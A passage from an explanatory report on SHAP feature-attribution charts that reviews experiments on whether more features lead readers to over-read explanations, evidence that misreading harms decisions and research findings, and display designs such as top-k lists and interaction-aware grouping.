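The count of 65,519 undetermined numbers assumes that any combination of the sixteen features might interact. If no features interact, each feature adds the same amount whichever others are already known. In the interventional version, v(S) is then the baseline plus the contributions of the features in S, and the chart determines all 65,536 values. If the features interact only in pairs, 120 numbers remain undetermined. If the model's output is a sum of decision trees, each at most three splits deep, 680 remain.

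Fried offers some support for this reply. The paper measures how much of a game the whole family of scores can capture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is between 0.90 and 1.00 for classical uses of the Shapley value, such as sharing airport landing fees or dividing a bankrupt estate, so little was hidden in these traditional problems. For a random game, the result is 0.089.

However, those problems are not trained models, and the measure covers all the scores together, while a SHAP chart shows only one. Fried suspects that interactions matter more in some uses, including feature attribution. A model with sixteen features may still be nearly additive, but models A and B show that its users could not learn this from a single chart.

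Even with an additive model, readers must guess how the output would change at other values of each feature. The number of these guesses grows in proportion to the number of features, which is much slower than doubling with each added feature. Questions about causes in the world also remain, as they did for the linear model with two instruments.

A reader who looks at only three bars may invent three reasons whether the chart has three bars or thirty. But more of those reasons could be wrong with thirty, because the top three bars may account for less of the prediction, or may rank highest only because of sampling noise or the way credit was split between features.

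Extra features can also rule out some causal stories. One reader of the loan chart guessed that the bank treated low pay as a sign that the applicant's trade was declining. If the model had a feature for the applicant's trade, the chart would show its contribution separately, and she would have less reason to think the income bar reflected it. Whether people over-read more as features are added therefore depends on how they use the longer list, and we cannot predict that from the count of undetermined numbers.

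## Do experiments show that more features make misreading worse?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have directly tested whether over-reading grows with the number of features, by varying that number and then asking readers causal or out-of-scope questions. Researchers have varied the number of inputs to a model and the length of an explanation, but they measured things like how well people predict the model's output, how long they take, or which explanation they prefer. Their results conflict, partly because "more features" meant something different in each study.

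### Predicting the model's output

The largest of these studies is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). In its four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

In the first experiment, some participants had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had a model that used eight, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and the other half saw only its predictions. Whichever model they had, participants saw all eight facts about every apartment, and on typical apartments the two models gave the same rounded price.

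After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model came closest. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-feature model did worse than people who saw no coefficients, even though they had enough information to calculate the answer. The researchers had planned to test the advantage of showing the two-feature model's coefficients, but they noticed the poor result for the eight-feature model only afterwards. Both results appeared again in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

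This is the best evidence that extra features make a model harder to follow, but it isn't evidence of over-reading, because the participants who could see the model had all the information they needed to answer correctly. Those who answered incorrectly may have made an arithmetic mistake or decided not to attempt the calculation.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked questions closer to those that readers of SHAP charts get wrong. They gave 1,000 people small models with two, three or five inputs, labelled only with letters. Participants first worked out a model's output for one case, then said what the output would be if one input changed.

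Of the 930 people who passed the checks, 77% answered the what-if question correctly for a decision tree, 62% for a logistic regression and 54% for a neural network, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Slack and colleagues compared accuracy with the number of operations the model performs, which tends to rise with the number of inputs. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but there was no clear trend for the other two types of model. The paper's abstract reports the decline without saying that it was clear only for decision trees. The researchers had planned to include a dataset with ten inputs, but dropped it because pilot participants took too long.

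Here too, participants could work out the answer to the what-if question because they had the model itself, which readers of a SHAP chart do not.

Longer explanations can also slow people down without making them less accurate. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so that participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge. To test the effect of length, they used rule sets of two, five or ten lines. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a change in the situation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

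Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to reach a correct answer, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. People also rated longer rule sets as slightly harder to use. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy, which depended much more on the kind of question. The odds of answering a what-if question correctly were roughly a quarter or a fifth of the odds for a simple prediction.

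Two design choices in the study may have hidden an effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty may have slowed people down rather than caused more errors. They also analysed only people who had passed a set of practice questions, which left 128 of the 300 recruited for the part about length.

### Noticing mistakes and choosing between models

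People who read too much into an explanation may also accept a prediction they should reject. Tests of whether people notice a model's mistakes therefore address over-reading somewhat more directly, though people can miss mistakes for other reasons.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it too high because they added the full amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this overestimate than those who didn't. The number of features had no strong effect, so the researchers used only the two-feature model in their final experiment.

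They attribute this to information overload, in which the visible coefficients distract people from the odd layout. In the final experiment, a message pointing out the layout largely removed the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who did not, which fits the explanation. But without the message, the difference appeared even though the model had only two coefficients to show, which weakens the link between overload and the number of features.

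People who could not see inside the model came closer to over-reading it. They guessed that it would price the odd apartments lower than it did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues infer that these participants expected the model to notice the unusual layout, as they had themselves. Nothing on the screen supported that expectation. But the researchers did not ask participants about it, and the people who seem to have held it had the least information rather than the longest explanation.

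In a pilot for the third experiment, people estimated the real price of each apartment before they saw the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-feature model gave estimates closer to the prediction they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the coefficients from earlier examples and applied them to the housing market. If so, people may find a short model easier to apply to real prices than a long one. This result runs against the idea that longer explanations always mislead people more, although estimating a price is not the same as claiming what causes it.

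*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) varied the number of features on the chart instead. The 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. They chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. The researchers tested both models on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

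Each participant made ten such choices, with charts that showed the top 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 features. Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features shown affected people's ability to choose the better model. They estimated the effect at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

If that interval applies to each added feature, it is compatible with large changes over the full range. The estimate is in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up effects. Someone who chooses correctly 50% of the time with one feature could then choose correctly anywhere from 37% to 75% of the time with nineteen. The statistical model also allowed the effect of length to differ between types of explanation, so a single estimate may not describe them all.

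A bigger problem is that many participants may not have used the bars. As a control, Dinu and colleagues showed some people "placebo" explanations with random importance scores. The others saw SHAP values or the weights of a simple linear model, either ridge or lasso. The table gives the share of correct choices. The "dense" data had 19 numerical features, and the "sparse" data had eight more, most of them yes/no columns for categories.

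| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the sparse data, people did better with random numbers than with either linear model, though not better than with SHAP. The researchers' explanation is that the screen also showed each model's error on the listing. Someone who always chose the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which is almost exactly how people did with random numbers. The instructions told people not to use this shortcut, and nobody has confirmed that they used it. But if they did and ignored the bars, adding more bars could not have made much difference.

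The placebo charts also nearly test over-reading. Random bars give no information about which model is better, so the right response to the bars alone would have been "cannot tell", but participants had to pick a model. If participants had been given that third option, the experiment could have shown whether people draw more conclusions from nineteen meaningless bars than from three.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) also found that people relied on other information. Participants judged whether a model was correct when it made a positive prediction, such as that someone earns over $50,000 a year. They always saw the person's details and the model's confidence score, and sometimes a SHAP chart.

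The first experiment used five features and 102 students. The students were right 61% of the time with SHAP and 59% without it, and reported about the same mental effort. The second used thirteen features and 57 people, mostly graduate students who knew something about SHAP, and again found no significant difference in accuracy or effort. The two experiments can't isolate the effect of the eight extra features, because the dataset, participants and design also changed. Weerts and colleagues had expected SHAP to save effort when there were too many features to keep in mind, and they left tests with more features to future work.

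The reasons participants wrote in the second experiment are more informative. For one student in the data, 11 of the 29 people who saw the SHAP chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. For another, 4 of 16 people with the chart mentioned paid maths classes, compared with 1 of 28 without it, although that feature's contribution was only −0.01. The researchers found no case where the chart made people stop mentioning a feature. A chart may therefore give readers more features to reason about, and a longer list could lead to more stories in this way. The written reasons don't show whether those stories went beyond what the chart supports. The researchers also chose these examples because the differences were large.

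### Preferring longer explanations

People often prefer a moderately long explanation to a short one. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations listing three features with explanations listing six. Participants read about a fictional person who had seen an online advertisement or applied for a loan, and chose the explanation they thought this person would prefer.

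In the first study, 216 participants preferred explanations with six features for both advertisements and refused loans. If two explanations differed only in length, an average participant would choose the longer one an estimated 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans. A second study, with 960 people, varied the size of the loan and whether the bank granted it. Participants again preferred six features, though not significantly when the bank refused a small loan.

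Ramon and colleagues did not test what people understood, and liking an explanation is a poor sign of reading it correctly. Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues generally found the feature importance chart detailed enough, but most read too much into it. A reader who finds six features satisfying may also read too much into them.

Longer explanations need not be less convincing either. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) cites experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues in which readers found longer rules no less plausible than shorter ones. In their own study, Baniecki and colleagues gave machine-learning experts a sequence of different explanations of the same medical prediction, and report that this improved the experts' decisions and confidence. That study added explanations rather than features, so it does not contradict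 the apartment experiments.

Some researchers fix the number of features in advance. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) turned SHAP values into short texts about customers who might leave a phone company and patients who might smoke. The datasets had 19 and 24 features, but every explanation used five, to keep it short and limit readers' mental effort. That choice is sensible, but without varying the number, the experiment can't show whether five is better than three or ten.

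### The closest evidence

The most relevant observation comes from unpublished pilot studies described in an appendix to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). The researchers asked people counterfactual questions about the predicted price of furniture and gave them importance scores for measurements such as length. Participants struggled once an item had three or more features, which the researchers put down to information overload.

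In the pilots, the researchers also noticed that how they defined the scores influenced how people used them, which is a possible cause of over-reading. They first defined a positive score as meaning that the measurement's value contributes to a high price. They realised that people could take this to mean that a longer item would cost more, so they replaced it with a shorter description.

The pilots involved both a change in the number of features and the kind of misreading people make with SHAP charts. But the paper gives no figures for either and does not connect the two. People who struggle with a question may also be less likely to over-read than people who find it easy, because they know they are unsure.

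*FINCH* (2025) introduces an interactive display of how features combine in a model. It reports a similar difficulty among people with a lot of machine-learning experience. Some took longer to understand the display as they added features, but all could use it after some help. The study did not count how often participants drew unsupported conclusions.

The table brings the experiments together. None of the full experiments counted "cannot tell" as a correct answer.

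| Study | Range | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 or 8 features in the model | Predicting the model's output | Best with 2 visible coefficients, worst with 8 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 2 or 8 features in the model | Correcting a bad prediction | No strong effect of the number |
| Slack and colleagues | 2, 3 or 5 inputs | Working out the output before and after a change | Accuracy fell with more operations, clearly only for decision trees |
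| Lage and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 lines of rules | Time, accuracy and rated difficulty | Slower and harder, no significant effect on accuracy |
| Dinu and colleagues | 1 to 19 features on the chart | Choosing the more accurate model | No evidence of an effect |
| Weerts and colleagues | 5 features, then 13 in a different experiment | Judging predictions with and without SHAP | No significant benefit from SHAP in either |
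| Ramon and colleagues | 3 or 6 features in the explanation | Preference | 6 preferred, except for refusals of small loans |
| *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* | 3 or more features (pilots) | Answering counterfactual questions | People struggled, no figures |

### How the results could fit together

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. If so, the number of features would matter most when people have to use every feature to get the answer. To predict the output of a linear model with eight features, a person has to multiply and add eight terms, and could make a mistake on any of them. In a set of rules, only the rule that fits the case matters, so a longer set mainly takes longer to search. In the Airbnb experiment, people could choose a model without looking at the bars.

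An applicant can mistake one bar for the effect of changing that feature just as easily on a chart with thirty bars as on a chart with three. The number of features seems more likely to matter when a reader combines several into one story, but nobody has tested either prediction.

Longer explanations could even make some people more careful. Lage and colleagues suggest that they might push people into the slower of the two modes of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes.

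Familiarity with the features may also explain some of the differences. In the experiments with aliens and lettered inputs, people had only the explanation to draw on, while nearly everyone has some idea of what makes an apartment expensive. If labels influence readers of attribution charts as they did in Wang and colleagues' scatterplot experiment, adding ten features with names like "savings" could lead people to form more causal stories than adding ten with names like "V14", even if both lists are equally hard to calculate with.

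Even a familiar feature can have an unexpected coefficient. The eight-feature apartment model gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient, to correct for its overlap with the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. Someone who read it as a fact about the market would have concluded that an extra room makes an apartment cheaper. The two-feature model had no such coefficient, so it offered no opportunity for this false causal story. But the researchers didn't ask participants any question that would have revealed whether they believed it.

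The apartment experiments changed how many features the model used, whereas the Airbnb experiment changed only how much of an existing ranking people saw. A model with more features can have more interactions that a chart leaves out. A longer chart of the same model takes more effort to read but leaves out fewer contributions, and these two effects could cancel out.

*φ-Table* (2025) illustrates both effects, though it did not test any readers. It approximates a random forest with a small table of regression coefficients, using only the three, five or seven features that SHAP ranks highest. Larger tables usually matched the model better, and most of the improvement often came between three and five features. In two datasets, however, the larger tables also made individual coefficients more ambiguous or less stable, which would give a reader less reason to trust any one of them.

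A direct test would have to vary the number of features in the model and the number on the chart separately, include out-of-scope questions with "cannot tell" as an option, and count how many unsupported conclusions each person draws. Suppose a reader mistakes 30% of the bars she looks at for the effect of a change. On average, she will draw 0.9 false conclusions from a chart with three bars and 3.6 from one with twelve, or 0.9 from the twelve-bar chart if she stops after the third bar. An experiment that asks about one bar per chart would find an error rate of 30% in all three cases.

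## Does over-reading change decisions and research findings?

A reader can draw an unsupported conclusion from a feature attribution and still make a good decision, so a study that aims to show harm from over-reading has to record both the conclusion and a worse decision that follows from it. Experiments on decisions mostly record only the decision, and the conclusion has to be inferred. Reviews of published research record what researchers concluded but not what happened as a result.

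### Counsellors and college graduates

The most realistic experiment took place at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor there must judge whether their risk of long-term unemployment, meaning being involuntarily out of work for a year or more, is low, medium or high. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave the counsellors a model that predicts this risk by combining many decision trees. Wan and colleagues report in an earlier paper on the same experiment that the model used 95 features.

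The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. The researchers randomly chose three centres, with 79 counsellors, to receive SHAP explanations. The other three, with 77 counsellors, were the control group. Every counsellor saw the model's risk level and the probability it was based on. Those in the SHAP group also saw six features. For a high-risk prediction, these were the six that raised the predicted risk most.

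The counsellors then kept the model's assessment or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. They counted a final assessment as correct if it was "high" for someone who had become long-term unemployed, or "medium" or "low" for someone who had not.

Wan and colleagues examined what happens when a displayed feature contradicts what counsellors believe. They inferred those beliefs from the control group's decisions rather than asking the counsellors. They used one regression to identify features associated with a high-risk prediction from the model, and another to identify features associated with counsellors raising or lowering the model's assessment. The results conflicted on college education, which the model tended to associate with higher risk, while counsellors tended to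 lower the risk level of college graduates.

The main analysis covers 5,728 high-risk predictions. Counsellors with SHAP were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the control group when college education was not among the six features SHAP displayed. The gap was 10.4 points larger, about 14 points in total, when college education was displayed. The researchers worked out which features SHAP would have displayed to the control group, so the comparison is between similar cases.

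Most of the extra loss came from predictions that counsellors changed. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the SHAP and control groups in percentage points, calculated by adding the paper's regression coefficients.

| Counsellor's decision | College education not among the six features | College education among the six features |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the high-risk prediction | −2.4 | −7.3 |
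| Changed it | +2.3 | −19.2 |

When college education was shown, SHAP raised confidence by about 0.17 points among counsellors who kept the prediction and lowered it by about 0.06 points among those who changed it.

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that, across the whole experiment, the explanations slightly increased confidence and had only a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. The harm that Wan and colleagues found therefore concerns one group of cases and is weak evidence about SHAP's average effect.

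### Misreading or distraction?

Wan and colleagues call the mechanism causal overattribution. In their account, a counsellor reads the model's output as a causal claim, such as that a college education leads to long-term unemployment. If she believes the opposite, the explanation draws her attention to that feature and away from others that matter, and she gives it too much causal weight.

This account combines a causal misreading with a loss of attention, and the experiment can't separate them. One counsellor might over-read the chart, conclude that the model treats degrees as a cause of unemployment, find this absurd and change the prediction. Another might understand the chart but spend so long puzzling over the degree that she overlooks the person's age. Both could make the same wrong decision.

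A third group could have helped to distinguish distraction from misreading. These counsellors would have seen the same six features highlighted, but not how they affected the risk, so they would have had the same distraction without any contributions to misread. Asking counsellors why they changed a prediction would also have helped.

The counsellors' belief about graduates may not have been the problem either. In the control group, accuracy was 43 points lower in most cases when counsellors changed a high-risk prediction, but only 16 points lower in cases where SHAP would have displayed college education. Counsellors who changed predictions about graduates were so right more often than those who changed predictions about other people. That advantage shrank with SHAP, but the paper's regressions don't show whether the counsellors changed more predictions or picked the wrong ones to change.

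Chance differences between the job centres are another possible explanation. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so an unlucky draw is quite possible. In their earlier paper, Wan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of counsellors in age, education, gender or years in the job, but the groups differed in how many candidates they saw each month. A difference between centres could produce the main result only if it affected graduates in particular, such as if some centres were in areas with more graduate jobs.

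The earlier paper also examined whether counsellors' confidence depended on how well an explanation matched their beliefs. The researchers identified the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments. Compared with no explanation, SHAP lowered confidence by 0.25 points when none of these features appeared in the explanation and raised it by only 0.03 when four or more did. The seven features are an imperfect measure of belief, since the counsellors made their final assessments after seeing the model's.

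### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tracked how explanations changed the weight people gave to each feature. Their first experiment used LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for similar cases. Like SHAP, LIME gives each feature a signed number, so the two methods' charts look much alike.

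The 607 participants, all laypeople, played an investment game. In each round they had 10 units of money and saw ten characteristics of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. If they didn't invest, they kept their 10 units. If they invested, they ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower didn't.

Participants first made ten decisions on their own. They then made 20 with the help of a model that predicted whether the borrower would repay, and one group also saw LIME explanations of the predictions. Finally, everyone judged the first ten borrowers again, without help and without being told that these were the same people. The table shows how often they made the more profitable choice.

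| Stage | Predictions only | Predictions with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's help | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With the model's help | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| After the model's help | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The group with explanations did worse than the group without, both while they saw the explanations and afterwards. Bauer and colleagues traced much of the difference to decisions about the most competitive borrowers. LIME showed that high competitiveness lowered the predicted chance of repayment. When the model nevertheless predicted that such a borrower would repay, participants with LIME refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without it. Participants with LIME made the correct decision in 53.5% of these cases, compared with 78.9% for those without it.

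The model had already taken competitiveness into account. If it still predicted repayment, the borrower's other characteristics outweighed the negative contribution. Participants who rejected the prediction because of that bar were counting competitiveness twice. Of the experiments on decisions, this comes closest to showing harm from over-reading, because participants' errors depended on what the explanation showed. But the researchers inferred participants' reasoning from their choices, without asking what they thought the bars meant.

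The explanations' effect on beliefs depended on what participants already believed. Participants distrusted very competitive borrowers from the start, and once they could no longer see the explanations, they gave competitiveness 149% more weight than they had initially. They had also relied heavily on agreeableness, which LIME showed to be almost irrelevant to the prediction. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back to relying on it heavily. They received no feedback on their decisions between rounds, so they could not learn which belief was costing them money.

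A second experiment, with 153 people from the German real estate industry, measured beliefs directly. Participants used sliders to say how many euros per square metre three features added to or took from an apartment's listing price: the city, whether the apartment had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. They then priced eight apartments and set the sliders again. Some worked alone, some saw a model's predictions, and some saw both the predictions and SHAP values.

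The experts who saw SHAP values changed their sliders by €299 on average, compared with about €166 in each of the other two groups. They moved them towards the SHAP values, which had about 50% more influence when their sign matched the expert's original belief. The extra influence appeared only for beliefs the expert had been confident about.

These experts used numbers about a model to revise their beliefs about a housing market. That may be sensible, because an accurate model can contain information about prices that an expert lacks. The revised beliefs also need not be causal, since someone can believe that apartments in Green-voting districts cost more without believing that the voters raise the price. The last task moved to Chemnitz, an eastern German city whose housing market is very different from those in Frankfurt and Cologne, the cities in the earlier stages. Bauer and colleagues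 report that the changed beliefs also affected related decisions like this one.

In the job centres, decisions got worse when an explanation contradicted people's beliefs, whereas in the investment game they got worse when it confirmed a belief. An organisation therefore can't prevent the problem just by hiding features that surprise its staff.

### More confidence without better decisions

The numbers on a SHAP chart depend on how "missing" features are defined, so a different version of Shapley values might lead to better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions. Some replaced missing features with zeros or averages, and others used values from real cases. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on financial, income and health risks. In each review,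 they decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

Each participant reviewed some cases with different versions of the explanation and some with no explanation. The layout stayed the same, so only the explanation's content varied. No version made participants more accurate than having no explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard technical measures of explanation quality, such as how few features receive most of the credit, also poorly predicted which explanations people found clear or useful.

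Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, which means relying too readily on a machine's advice. The risk is plausible, since more confident people may check less carefully. But participants' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same, so the study does not show that their decisions got worse. The researchers also did not test whether participants drew causal conclusions. The explanations combined a bar chart with short written reasons, so the chart may not account for all the added confidence.

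*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that explanations can encourage people to accept wrong advice. In this online experiment, 200 people classified prices with the help of an AI system, and only some of them saw which features had contributed to its recommendations. The experiment measured how often people gave up their own correct judgement for a wrong recommendation.

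Matschak and colleagues found two opposing effects of perceived transparency. People who considered the system more transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong recommendations. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more wrong recommendations. The study found no comparable pattern for correct recommendations that could have fixed a person's mistake.

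The effects go in opposite directions, so they do not establish that explanations made people's decisions worse overall. The researchers controlled who saw an explanation, but they measured trust and responsibility without controlling them, so other differences between participants could explain part of the link. A person can also trust a system too much without holding any false belief about what a contribution means. The experiment is therefore evidence of over-reliance, but over-reading may or may not be the cause.

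### Researchers as readers

Researchers often use SHAP to learn about customers or markets rather than about the model itself. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, 56 of them in leading journals. Of the 181, 77 (about 42.5%) treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data.

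For example, one study used SHAP values to identify the smartphone features that customers prefer. Another used them to find what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and to recommend actions to managers. One even proposed machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

These studies don't all make causal claims. The claim that customers with certain characteristics are more likely to leave is about correlation, and a company can test it on new customers. A claim about what drives satisfaction is harder to defend, since it suggests that changing the driver would make guests happier. The 42.5% includes both kinds of claim, and the review did not establish how many of the conclusions were false.

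To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME on simulated data. They had written the rules that produced the data, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They checked two things:

- direction, meaning whether the explanation correctly implied that the outcome would rise or fall when a feature changed
- strength, meaning whether the explanation ranked the features in the order of their true importance.

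The explanations often did well on average, but their quality varied widely. A reliable explanation required an accurate model, but some explanations were very poor even when the model predicted accurately. The main cause of errors was correlation between features. Other complications in the data, such as interactions, made little practical difference.

An extreme case shows how correlation can mislead. Suppose a shop always spends the same amount on advertising as on discounts. Each pound of advertising adds one pound of sales, and discounts add nothing. All three models below predict sales perfectly on the shop's data. The table shows their interventional SHAP values for a week when advertising and discount spending are each £10 above average.

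| Model of sales | Contribution of advertising | Contribution of discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +10 | 0 |
| Discounts | 0 | +10 |
| 2 × discounts − advertising | −10 | +20 |

Only the first model correctly shows what increases sales. A researcher who happened to train the third could report that advertising hurts sales, and no test of predictive accuracy on such data would reveal the mistake. When many different models are equally accurate, statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

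Wang and colleagues suggest training several such models and comparing their explanations. In their simulations, explanations were more reliable when the models agreed on them, especially on the strength of features. Agreement in the models' predictions was much less informative about whether the explanations were reliable. Disagreement between explanations is a useful warning sign, but models can also agree on a wrong explanation. If the shop's analyst used several methods that split credit evenly between identical features, every chart would show +5 for discounts, even though discounts have no effect.

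The ranking of features also depends on the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. For explanations of the same prediction, the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. A paper that reports only one method's ranking therefore doesn't show how much the ranking might change with another method.

Rerunning the model would reveal some errors in published papers, such as the one-unit reading of contributions that Sarpong and Commey report. But the claim that advertising hurts sales would pass this check, because raising the advertising input in the third model does lower its prediction.

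### When the guess is right

Over-reading can also lead to a good decision. At a manufacturer of high-power semiconductors, researchers used SHAP values to decide which production processes to improve. The SHAP values could not establish that changing those processes would reduce defects, but a field experiment showed that it did.

The researchers had good reason to run that experiment, because all they had from SHAP was a promising hypothesis. Wang and colleagues recommend the same approach for business research, using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. A company that skipped the test and happened to be right would gain just as much from its new process, but it could not know from the SHAP values alone that it wasn't about to make the shop's mistake with advertising.

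Correct guesses may be common, since explanations in the simulations often matched the true effects on average. They are also easier to overlook than losses of accuracy, because a sound decision based on weak reasoning looks like any other sound decision. A count of unsupported conclusions, such as the one in the business review, therefore doesn't show how much harm they caused. Estimating the harm would require knowing how many of the 77 studies reached false conclusions and how many managers acted on them, and neither figure is available.

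## Can a different display reduce over-reading?

A designer can present the same SHAP values as a short list, a different kind of chart or a paragraph of text. Any of these might reduce over-reading, but most tests have measured only whether people read the display correctly or liked it, and people who read a chart correctly can still over-read it.

### Showing fewer contributions

The simplest change is to show only the largest contributions. A top-k list shows the k largest, while a threshold hides every contribution below a certain size. With fewer bars to misread, readers might draw fewer false conclusions, though how much useful information they lose depends on what the display hides.

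Suppose a bank's model uses twelve features, with a baseline of 0.70, and gives an applicant 0.61.

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 |
| Years in current job | +0.09 |
| Debt | −0.08 |
| Missed payments | −0.07 |
| Home ownership | +0.07 |
| Length of credit history | +0.06 |
| Recent loan applications | −0.06 |
| Savings | +0.02 |
| Loan amount, loan term, dependants | −0.01 each |
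| Age | +0.01 |

A top-three list shows income at −0.10, years in the job at +0.09, debt at −0.08 and "all others" at 0.00. The last figure is correct because the other nine contributions cancel out, but a reader will probably conclude that those nine features made no difference. Without their signs, the nine contributions add up to 0.32, more than the 0.27 for the three listed features. They include the applicant's missed payments, which count against her almost as much as her debt.

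Splitting the remainder by sign fixes this but makes the list one line longer. The list then ends with "other features, positive: +0.16" and "other features, negative: −0.16", so the reader can see that large contributions have cancelled out.

A threshold of 0.05 would show seven bars and hide only small ones. It limits the size of each hidden contribution but not their total, and small contributions can add up, as in the earlier example with 30 features. Both methods also need a cut-off, and random sampling in the software may decide which side of it a feature falls on. Debt and missed payments, for example, are only 0.01 apart here.

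Shortening the chart doesn't stop readers from mistaking a single bar for the effect of changing that feature. Dinu and colleagues varied the chart's length but did not measure over-reading.

### Grouping features that interact

Designers can also shorten a chart by merging features. They can choose the groups in advance, for example by putting related or correlated features together. *CafGa* (2025), a tool for explaining language models, lets users decide how finely to divide a text before it calculates the contributions.

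*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) instead groups features based on the model's behaviour. Its method, iSHAP, puts features together when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Models A and B from the start of the report, which have identical SHAP charts when both features are "yes", illustrate this. The table shows how far the expected output rises above the baseline of 25 when only some features are known.

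| Known features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Feature 2 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Both | 75 | 75 |

The method has five steps:

1. For each pair of features, it compares their separate effects with their joint effect. In model A the separate effects add up to 50 and the joint effect is 75, so the features interact. In model B both figures are 75. With more than two features, the method repeats the comparison with different sets of other features known, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the average difference is zero.
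2. It draws a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between each pair that interacts.
3. It considers only groups whose members are connected in the graph, directly or through other features.
4. It scores each way of dividing the features into groups and keeps the one with the lowest score.
5. It calculates new Shapley values with each group as a single player, so the sum rule still holds.

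The score in step 4 is

(prediction − baseline − sum of the groups' separate effects)² + λ × (number of pairs that share a group).

The first part measures how far the sum of the groups' effects is from the prediction. The second part penalizes large groups, and the analyst chooses λ to set how strongly. Without this penalty, one group containing every feature would always get the lowest score. In model A, separate features score (75 − 50)² = 625 and a single group scores λ, so the method groups them if λ is below 625. In model B, separate features score 0, so the method keeps them separate.

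The reader of model A now sees one bar of 75, made up of 50 from the separate effects and 25 from the interaction. The reader of model B sees two bars of 37.5. The grouped bar shows the first reader that neither feature's share has a clear meaning by itself, which a separate bar for each feature could not show. It still doesn't show the effect of changing a feature. If one feature in model A becomes "no", the output falls by 100, not 75.

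Xu and colleagues apply iSHAP to a hospital patient with Covid-19. SHAP gave high blood pressure a positive contribution to the patient's predicted survival, although it is a known risk factor. iSHAP grouped it with diabetes and the patient's age, 55. The researchers explain that the two conditions count less against a patient of 55 than against the much older patients who make up most of the data. This reading is more sensible than "high blood pressure helps", but the group itself shows only that the three features interact.

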